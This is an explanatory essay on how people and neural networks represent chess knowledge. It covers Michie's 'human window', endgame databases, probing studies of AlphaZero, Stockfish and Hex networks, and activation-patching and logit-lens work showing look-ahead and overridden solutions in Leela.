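Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who spent years on chess endings, described the difficulty in terms of program size and speed. *High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (Michie, 1982) considers problems for which every sufficiently short program is too slow and every sufficiently fast one is too large. A program that searches from the rules of chess is short, but it takes far too long on a long ending. A database answers at once but takes up a great deal of memory. A person can't do that much calculation or memorize that much data. Michie called the range in between, where a method is small enough to learn and quick enough to carry out in one's head, the "human window".

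Notes by JMC (1980) show the same trade-off in Thompson's ending, queen against rook. The full table has about two million positions, and JMC looked for ways to fit it into a small computer or a chess toy. One idea was to store a smaller table and search further ahead. Black usually has about five moves that don't lose the rook quickly and White has about ten plausible ones, so a program could look six or perhaps eight plies ahead and consult the smaller table there. JMC concluded that the ideas so far were not quite good enough.

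Michie also wanted programs to teach. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for the US Army Research Institute, proposed a new kind of expert system (a program that gives advice in a specialist field) that would master a subject and be skilled at teaching it to a human partner. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted both computers and people to be able to read the system's rules, and considered it dangerous to automate tasks such as air traffic control or warnings of nuclear accidents without that. They demanded what this report calls instruction, in subjects that no human had mastered.

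Michie and Hayes-Michie didn't expect experts to supply the words. According to the report, experts are confident that they can state the rules they use, but this confidence is mostly unfounded, and the more complex a skill is, the less of it they can put into words. A master teaches an apprentice largely through a well-chosen series of examples. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore looked for programs that could form concepts from examples.

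One of these was CIGOL, which Stephen Muggleton developed. In a recorded session, the user gave it chess positions with two kings and a rook and told it they were illegal. In the first, the white king stood on c4 and the black king on d5. In the second, they stood on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the white king on the c-file, the black king on the d-file and the rook where it stood was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then formed a new relation, labelled "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user for a name. The user recognised the relation and typed "adjacent".

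Winning a difficult ending is far harder than recognising illegal positions. The project chose queen against two bishops, an ending where Thompson's database had overturned the textbook verdict. The endgame scholar John Roycroft sent 13 masters and specialists a single perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features or phases. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity.

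The first respondent found the play very hard to understand and saw no particular phases, though some features recurred, such as sudden long queen moves to control important squares. The second divided the win after moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third after moves 10 and 43. The third also compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The second respondent doubted the value of such divisions, could imagine all the moves as one long manoeuvre, and wrote that in translating for humans "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" They also suspected that there was no organised pattern that a player could use to find the manoeuvres in the right order.

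### Do some good moves have no short explanation?

The claim that they do is sometimes based on a counting argument. A table recording whether White wins in each of N positions can be filled in 2^N ways, but there are fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions shorter than N − 10 bits. So fewer than one table in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits, and almost all have no pattern that would make them appreciably shorter.

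This proves little about chess, because a chess table isn't random. A few pages of code containing the rules of the game and the backward procedure can reproduce the whole database, so strictly speaking, every endgame database has a very short description. But nobody can use that description at the board, because getting from it to a move takes an enormous amount of calculation. The claim therefore has to be that no description is both short and quick to apply, which are the two conditions of Michie's window.

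File sizes provide some of the evidence for this narrower claim. Lichess says the seven-piece databases take up about 18 terabytes in their most compact common format and cover more than 400 trillion positions. That is roughly a third of a bit per position, so the format exploits a lot of regularity, but 18 terabytes is still far more than anyone could learn. However, a compression program doesn't look for chess concepts, and a good concept might save much more space.

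The three replies about the 71-move win support the same conclusion, but they are weak evidence. Michie and Hayes-Michie attribute the other ten people's silence to awe at the problem's complexity, though they may also have been too busy for an unusual request. Those who did reply worked mainly from one sample game, and the second respondent thought more examples would have helped.

Players did learn some of these endings, which counts against the claim. Roycroft had said that he had mastered rook against knight, an ending nobody fully understood before a database existed. When Kopec and Niblett tested him against the database in 1980, he made no mistakes. He then studied two bishops against knight, which most players had considered a draw, and achieved what Michie and Hayes-Michie call at least partial mastery. He describes a sample win in five phases. In the third, White has to reach one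 of only four known positions to drive the black king out of its defensive corner. The fourth lasts more than 20 moves, appears in no textbook and is at times marked by what he calls "excruciating slowness and mystery". The English grandmaster John Nunn, one of the 13 people on Roycroft's list, later wrote *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, a book of practical methods he worked out from the databases.

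Queen against rook has a short rule too. It relies on zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing but has to move. In one example, the white king is on c6 and the queen on a5, with the black king on b8 and the rook on b7. If Black is to move, every move loses the rook or allows checkmate. If White is to move, the queen gives check on e5, then on a1, and returns to a5. The black king steps away and back during these checks, so the same position arises with Black to move. (If the king steps to c8 after the first check, the queen mates on e8.) DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, points out that the last 16 moves of Browne's win consist of repeated zugzwangs and recommends the technique to anyone playing this ending.

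These rules don't reproduce the database. Browne needed 50 moves where 30 would have been enough. The second respondent in the queen-against-bishops study accepted this, because a player needs an organised procedure that wins but doesn't have to find the shortest win. Michie had similarly noted in 1982 that human experts could usually find acceptable approximate solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. A player rarely needs to know why a database ranks one winning queen move above another that takes three moves longer, and there may be no short reason.

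Even when only one move wins, there is sometimes a short reason for it. With two bishops, Black can draw by reaching a fortress (a set-up the stronger side can't break) that analysts described in the 1760s. According to the second respondent, White had so few choices around move 44 because almost any other queen move would have let Black reach it. So a move can have a one-sentence reason even if nobody can summarise the 71-move win it belongs to. The moves of a 549-move win need not all have such reasons, and players have little incentive to look for them, since the fifty-move rule would turn most wins of that length into draws.

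No database covers chess with all its pieces, so engines rely on approximations such as trained networks. Leela's transformer, which has 191 million weights, picks a good move in a single pass for almost any position, including a vast number that were not in its training data. It is very fast and tiny compared with a table of the whole game, so compact methods for playing chess well do exist. But it is still much too large for a person to learn. A player could use it only if some of what it computes matched concepts the player recognises, such as a threat or an unsafe king, and researchers have looked for such concepts in its activations.

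## Which human concepts the network represents

A short program can compute whether a king is in check. To find out whether a network also represents this fact, researchers record the network's activations on many positions and try to predict the fact from those activations alone, using a model called a probe. They have found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network this way, although nobody programmed them in. But finding a concept does not show that the network uses it to choose a move, and testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

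### How a probe works

The researcher first writes the concept as a function c of the position. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. For material, c is the total value of the player's pieces minus that of the opponent's. The researcher then runs the trained network on a large set of positions and stores the activations z₁, z₂, … of one layer, together with the value of c for each position.

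The probe is a weighted sum of these activations:

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights stay as they are. Only the probe's weights w and the constant b change, so as to minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (gₙ − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here gₙ is the prediction for position n, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the total for every weight that isn't zero, so the probe keeps only the activations that reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit coincidences in the particular positions used to train it. The researcher picks λ by trying several values on a separate set of positions.

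The test uses positions that were not used to fit the probe. Suppose a concept takes the values 2, 0, −1 and −1 in four of them, and the probe predicts 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. The squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing the average value, 0, every time gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6. The score, called r², is 1 − 0.5/6 = 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Yes-or-no concepts get a similar score, in which 90 percent correct counts as 0.8 and random guessing as 0.

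A probe's high score means little without controls, because a powerful enough probe could compute the concept from the board position regardless of what the network had learned. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple. They also fit it to the raw input and to the activations of an untrained network, and train it to predict random numbers in place of the concept. If the probe does clearly better with the trained network's activations than in these controls, the network's layers have represented the concept in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

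### AlphaZero's network during training

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied this method in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The team, from DeepMind and Google Brain, included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. The journal version (2022) has the same title and revises some of the results.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. They programmed another 116, most of them narrower, such as forks, pins, open files and various kinds of weak pawn. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block ends in 16,384 activations, 256 for every square. They trained the network for a million steps, saved copies along the way, and fitted a separate probe for every concept, block and saved copy. Most probes had 100,000 positions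 for fitting and 30,000 others for testing, all drawn from a set of 100,000 human games. They left out the search, so the results concern only the policy and value.

The researchers plotted the scores for each concept as a surface over training time and depth in the network, and called this a what-when-where plot. A second training run gave very similar plots.

| Concept | What the probes found |
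|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from the tenth block on, after 64,000 steps |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | Score rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's material score | Later blocks predict it less well after 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish's threats | Fairly low, with a peak in the early blocks |
| Stockfish's imbalance (a bonus for combinations such as the bishop pair) | Readable in early blocks, not in the last |
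| Number of own pawns on the colour of one's own bishop | Low even at its best |

The first row is the most surprising, because AlphaZero was never given Stockfish's score, which combines all of Stockfish's other terms, yet a weighted sum of activations halfway through the network reproduces three quarters of the score's variation. Many concepts can hardly be read from the activations until about 32,000 training steps, after which they quickly become easier to read. Scores for most concepts also rise through the first ten blocks and then level off. The rise is gradual partly because a convolutional network needs several layers to follow a bishop's diagonal across the board.

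The concepts that probes predicted poorly mostly involved pawns, and a few of the scores stayed near zero throughout. The probe may be at fault. There are more pawns than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations, and the sparsity penalty discourages the probe from using them all. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with a hypothetical network that marks a capturable queen by an activation on the queen's square. A sparse probe would keep only the weights for squares where queens are often capturable, so it would miss some captures that the network had represented. The low score for threats may also arise because Stockfish's function weights each threat by its value, and AlphaZero may value threats differently. Probes predicted narrower concepts well, such as whether the player can capture the queen.

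When a probe's score for a concept drops in the later blocks, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or it may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The probe can't distinguish between these two cases.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. McGrath and colleagues take these errors, together with the mate threats, as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead.

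They also tried to predict the network's value from the concepts, which at least connects the concepts to an output. When they used only piece counts, the fitted weights came close to the traditional piece values after 128,000 training steps. When they used six of Stockfish's broader terms, material mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The exact timing is less certain. In the preprint, material appears at 16,000 steps and space (safe squares in the centre) comes late, but in the journal version, which averages three training runs, both are detectable at 2,000.

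### Openings and Kramnik's assessment

If AlphaZero acquires human concepts, it might also repeat the history of human chess. To compare AlphaZero's development with that history, McGrath and colleagues measured how widely the choices of White's first move were spread, in bits of entropy. White has twenty possible first moves, which would give log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all were equally likely.

| | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves with the same entropy |
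|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 | about 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | about 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | about 3.7 |

AlphaZero began by trying every opening move and gradually discarded the bad ones, while humans at first played almost nothing but the king's pawn and added alternatives over centuries. The comparison is rough because only 135 recorded games from before 1800 were available, and most were by fairly strong players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. AlphaZero also chose its self-play moves partly at random, so inferior moves kept some probability of being played.

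AlphaZero learned the standard openings quickly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, soon after it had learned what the pieces are worth. It did not always learn the same openings, as four training runs with different random seeds showed in the Ruy Lopez. Black's main third moves there are pawn to a6 and knight to f6, the Berlin defence. Chess theorists long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular at the top level. Two of the runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave a6 nearly as much. A causal explanation of why one copy of AlphaZero plays the Berlin would therefore have to include chance events in its training, even though those events do not help justify the move.

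Kramnik reviewed games between copies saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps before he saw the other results. The copy at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, and Kramnik thought this was because the earlier copy evaluated material only crudely. At 64,000 steps, he thought the main gain was in king safety, as the program made long-term sacrifices that its predecessor underestimated. At 128,000 steps, it predicted more accurately which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material. The order of these gains agrees with the value analysis.

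Kramnik also had the impression that tactical skill came before positional skill. To check, the team had the copies play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained an estimated 365 Elo in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Over the next interval, it gained 152 and 123, respectively. The differences fit Kramnik's impression, but they are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

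### Stockfish's network and its predecessor

Stockfish allowed a more direct comparison while it still contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two in version 14.1 on 100,000 positions generated by Leela. They first predicted the network's score from the 13 terms of the hand-written evaluation, without examining the network's internals. For each term, they calculated a Shapley value, the average gain in r² from adding that term to every possible combination of the others.

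| Term | Learned evaluation | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| "Winnable" (lowers the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Nine other terms together | 0.076 | 0.149 |

The right-hand column adds up to 1, as it should, because the terms account for all of the hand-written score. The left-hand column adds up to about 0.75. Pálsson and Björnsson report elsewhere that the old terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's score, which is hard to reconcile with their table. On either figure, a large part of the learned evaluation is not a weighted sum of the concepts that Stockfish's programmers wrote down.

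Pálsson and Björnsson then fitted probes to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read after that layer, "winnable" more than four times as easy, but king safety and threats still matched poorly. The network appears to have its own version of king safety, which resembles the programmers' formula only slightly. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king at once, and the network scored such attacks more realistically. It also recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, for which the older evaluation needed a search. A commentator who explained the network's score by citing Stockfish's old king-safety term would often be wrong about the cause, even if the comment sounded right.

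### Concepts in Hex

In Hex, players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A beginner soon learns the bridge, a pattern of two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are effectively connected. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues looked for nine such patterns in an AlphaZero-style program that another researcher had trained on a 9×9 board.

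The researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. They then counted only how much better the network's probe did than a probe fitted to these scrambled boards, which was a stricter control than a comparison with the raw input. Patterns that could decide the game at once were easiest to read in the last layers, and patterns that would matter later were easiest to read in the middle layers.

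They also tested whether the program could use a concept. For each useful pattern, they built 100 boards on which the program would win if it completed the pattern and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, it passed these tests. Play generally began to improve before the probes did, which suggests that the search found the patterns first and training then stored them in the network. One would expect this order from AlphaZero's training loop.

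Dead cells were an exception. A stone in a dead cell cannot affect the result whatever its colour, and human players learn not to waste moves on them. In 25 percent of the tests, the trained program still filled a dead cell. Its training rewarded a win regardless of how long it took, so a useless move in a won position carried no penalty. A concept that people find useful, even for proving facts, can be of little use to the network. Lovering and colleagues state that they did not test whether errors in representing a concept cause errors in play.

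### Newer networks

Newer designs have since replaced the networks these early studies examined. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the chess experiments on the same network.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), however, found that human concepts became harder to detect in the later layers of Google DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess network. Probes for six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, reached about 85 percent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. On Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 percent.

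The evidence is too weak to establish Lomasov and colleagues' conclusions that the deeper layers process positions in a way alien to humans and that the network relies on memorised patterns. McGrath and colleagues had already found similar drops in probe accuracy in AlphaZero, and such drops could mean that the network had already used the information. The Chess960 set has only 40 positions per concept, and a probe fitted to ordinary positions may fail on unusual ones even if the network handles them well.

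### From readable to used

A probe measures a correlation between a property and the network's activations. It does not show whether the network uses that property in its predictions, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Activations can also contain information left over from earlier steps that no later layer uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

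The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can beat chance even when the concept is absent from the activations, as long as a correlated feature is present. One activation in AlphaZero's first block could cause this error. It responds to a pattern around the square e4, but in human games it also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, because the pattern occurs almost only in openings. A probe for rooks in the corners could therefore beat chance using this activation, which receives no information about the corners. Testing the probe on new positions from the same kind of games would not reveal the error.

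The scores are averages over tens of thousands of positions, so they don't show whether a concept decided a particular move, even if the network uses that concept. In the earlier example of the two rooks, a network might represent the open file perfectly and still move the a1 rook because the other rook has to guard f2. The search can also override the network's first choice, and these probes did not cover the search.

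Successful probes do not show that the rest of the network consists of human concepts. AlphaZero's probe scores mostly level off halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select the move or compute something outside their list of concepts. They also used a method that needs no list. It splits each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns, or 720 in all. One pattern in the third block shows how many enemy pieces can reach each square. Most patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained, and McGrath told ChessBase that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet". *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes how later researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught some to grandmasters.

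Despite these doubts, the networks likely use some of what the probes found. Probes began to detect concepts in AlphaZero at about the time its play changed, and Kramnik noticed some of the same changes without seeing the probe results. The Hex program won games that it could win only by completing the pattern. This evidence is not proof, because a program that improves in general will improve on many measures at once.

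A causal test involves changing the activations and observing the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by intervention. For a probe with weights w, the usual intervention replaces the activations z with z + γw, where γ sets the size of the change. If the network uses the concept, its output should change as if the concept had changed on the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on networks that play Othello, flipping a piece's colour in the activations but not in the game. A probe fitted to ordinary Othello worked about as well on boards from a variant of the game. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, cites Adam Karvonen's similar finding that a language model trained only on the moves of chess games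 represents the board and uses that representation. These tests concern where pieces stand, and a concept such as king safety is much harder to isolate.

Litman intervened on components instead of concepts. He used Maia-3, a transformer that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, and measured the effect on moves that fork the king and queen. For knight forks, the influential heads were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700, although the weights were the same. Findings about where a network handles a tactic may therefore hold only for the settings tested.

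In other networks, the information a probe can read doesn't always match the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects and found that probes could read the count from some late activations that no longer affected the answer. Probes could read little from some earlier activations, although replacing these changed the answer. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing or unimportant. Results also depend on how researchers fit the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes without a penalty on their weights predict well but fail intervention tests, while probes with a squared penalty, chosen by how well they intervene, mostly pass. McGrath and colleagues used a penalty, but they chose its size by how well the probe predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many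 features a probe relies on affect only the probe's reading, while a smaller shared set also affects the network's behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues explained in their preprint why they had not intervened. If a queen shields its own king from a rook, moving the queen out of the rook's line removes the threat to the queen but puts the king in check, so the two concepts cannot change independently on the board. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may create a combination that never occurs in chess, and the later layers may produce meaningless output. Work on Leela has since gone beyond testing one concept at a time, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses interventions to follow features through the whole network.

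## How the network computes a move, and where its calculation is overruled

Researchers have changed a network's activations to find out why it chose a particular move. They worked mainly with Leela's transformers and mostly without the search, so the results concern the policy's first choice. They found that the network computes some of the moves that would come later in the game, and that in some positions its middle layers favour the winning move but its last layer does not.

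### Testing for look-ahead

A network could find a good move because it has learned what promising moves look like, such as a knight landing where it attacks the king and queen at once. It could also work out what would happen after the move, as a human player does when calculating a line. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for this second ability in a Leela network with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14 (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024).

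The network's design made the test easier. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads pass information between squares. At the end, it computes a move's score from only two of these lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the lists for those moves' squares.

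Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which simple rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela could solve. They also discarded the puzzles that the main network got wrong, because they would not have known which of many wrong lines to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's move separately, in plies, so the rook move is the third move of the line.

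Their main method, activation patching, takes three runs of the network. The first run uses the puzzle position, and the second uses the same position with one piece added, removed or shifted. Jenner and colleagues picked changes that altered the main network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that the difference would matter more to a calculation than to a rule of thumb. In the third run, they use the puzzle position again, but overwrite the activations of one square in one layer with those from the second run and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the winning move loses a lot of probability, the move depended on information stored on that square in that layer.

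In the example, the two boards differ only at h6, so that square matters most in the early layers. In the late layers, g6 matters most, because the knight lands there and the final score depends directly on that square. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, which is empty, and the rook reaches it only on the third move.

The pattern holds across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Overwriting the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Overwriting the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

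For the rook move to influence the choice of the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries it. A head has a weight for every pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096, and the network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position. Jenner and colleagues set one of them to zero, the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 18. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, the effect of the single weight was smaller, so this connection can't be the whole mechanism.

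Another 78 heads have weights that match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network uses them to compute what a piece would do after its next move. To test this in the example, they would block all information that the rook heads carry from h4 to other squares, except to the rook's current square. The network could then still compute the rook's move to h4 but not the checkmate it gives from there. They ran this test on puzzles with lines longer than three moves. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads of other pieces had little effect.

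Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. For each square y, the probe computes the score (U h_y) · (V h₁), where h_y is the list of activations for y, h₁ is the list for the first move's target square, and U and V are matrices fitted in training. It predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92 percent of the puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

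These results are strong evidence about the selected puzzles, but those puzzles are unusual. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest of the selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares one line of play with another.

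### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead the same network looks and how it compares lines. Probes could still find the target square of the fifth move, but for the seventh they did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Overwriting the fifth move's square affected most groups of puzzles, while overwriting the seventh's had a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven plies are close to the network's limit; a Stockfish line can be many times longer.

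Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land and found that the mechanism varies, so the head that explains one puzzle may not explain the next. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's target square. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also contributes more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer contributes more when it doesn't.

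The role of the opponent's moves is less clear. Probes could read them from the activations with high accuracy, but overwriting the activations on their squares barely changed the network's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues had noticed this too and suggested that the replies in their puzzles might be too obvious to need much computation. They added that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

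To look for alternative lines, Cruz needed positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and had a clear continuation for both. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Overwriting the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to compute continuations for both moves, with each continuation affecting the choice between them, but this does not amount to a tree search like Leela's. The effects were modest, and the groups that Cruz analysed had between 36 and 111 puzzles.

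Cruz could not establish whether the network plans or recognises elaborate patterns. The network may have learned in training that a sacrifice on g6 opens the h-file for a rook, in which case it would have information about h4 without working out the moves in sequence. The difference would matter in unfamiliar positions, where a learned pattern might not apply. It matters less for explaining the knight move, since in both cases information about the rook's later arrival on h4 helped produce that move.

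### A policy at every layer

Activation patching shows which squares matter in a layer, but not which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues extended a method called the logit lens to Leela. They took the activations after a given layer, zeroed out everything the later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps, and fed the result into the network's usual policy output. This gave a complete policy for every layer without further training. They then had these policies play against each other.

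| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength grows quickly at first, hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 11, and then rises by 1,151 points in the last three layers, which is 60 percent of the total. The late rise begins in layer 12, where L12H12 brings information about the third move to the first move's square. This timing fits the look-ahead results but doesn't by itself prove that look-ahead causes the rise.

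Until about layer 12, the network's ranking of the moves has almost nothing in common with its final ranking. The probabilities are about as concentrated in the early layers as in the late ones, so the network does not start with a blurred version of the final policy and gradually sharpen it. One puzzle that the network solves shows how much its first choice can change from layer to layer. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3, because after White takes it with the h-pawn, Black's rook gives checkmate on h6.

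| Layer | First choice | Its probability | Probability of the winning knight move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | Queen takes on e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 14 | Knight to g3 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The early choices are captures, and the queen check on g1 loses the queen. The rook move in layer 12 is the one that gives mate on the next turn, after the sacrifice.

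The network never uses these intermediate policies to choose its moves. They come from passing the activations of earlier layers through an output stage trained on the last layer, so some of the preferences may be artifacts of the method. But they can't all be, since the policies play sensible chess and generally get stronger in later layers.

### Forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final policy doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 of them using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles in which the full network can continue the winning line once someone plays the first correct move for it, giving more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves.

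The winning line gives up material in 87.3 percent of these puzzles. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3 percent of cases. Part of this pattern comes from the filter, which favours sacrifices. The difference is still large in an ordinary sample of 10,000 puzzles, where 57 percent of forgotten puzzles and 26 percent of solved ones involved sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of various sizes.

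In forgotten puzzles, the network's value output usually favors the correct move, even though its policy favors another. Sandmann and colleagues used the value output to compare the positions after each of these moves, and in 97.0 percent of the puzzles the correct move led to the higher estimated probability of winning. This comparison takes two further runs of the network, one for each new position, while the policy is computed in a single run on the original board.

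Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead, which suggests that the middle layers do not find the solution by luck. The third move's target square again had an outsized effect, and a probe could identify the third move in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, against 90 percent of solved ones. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. In one forgotten mate in two, removing that weight reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8 percent to 1.0 percent, so the information about the mate was still raising the move's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it.

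Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The network still solves 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles after the last layer's attention heads, so in most cases the final feed-forward step overrides the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they took terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

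Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(after m) − c(now))

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the term. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tried to reverse the preference inside the network. Using ordinary positions, they calculated which direction of change in the activations would increase one of these terms, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The best single setting, which reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats in layer 13, recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the ordinary sample, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 percent to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

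The intervention supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. It also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so in those cases it was not recovering an earlier solution. Winning moves in puzzles are usually forcing, so making a network more aggressive should help with puzzles in general. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the network implements the preference. Their results also don't show that the steered network would play better games, and the puzzle-only training that Miłosz and colleagues tried is a reason to doubt that it would.

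The preference for safety is probably useful most of the time. Most of the solutions that the network finds and then loses are lost in the last layer, which also adds about 600 Elo. A rule such as "don't give away a piece for nothing" is right in most positions, but the network also applies it in some where it is wrong.

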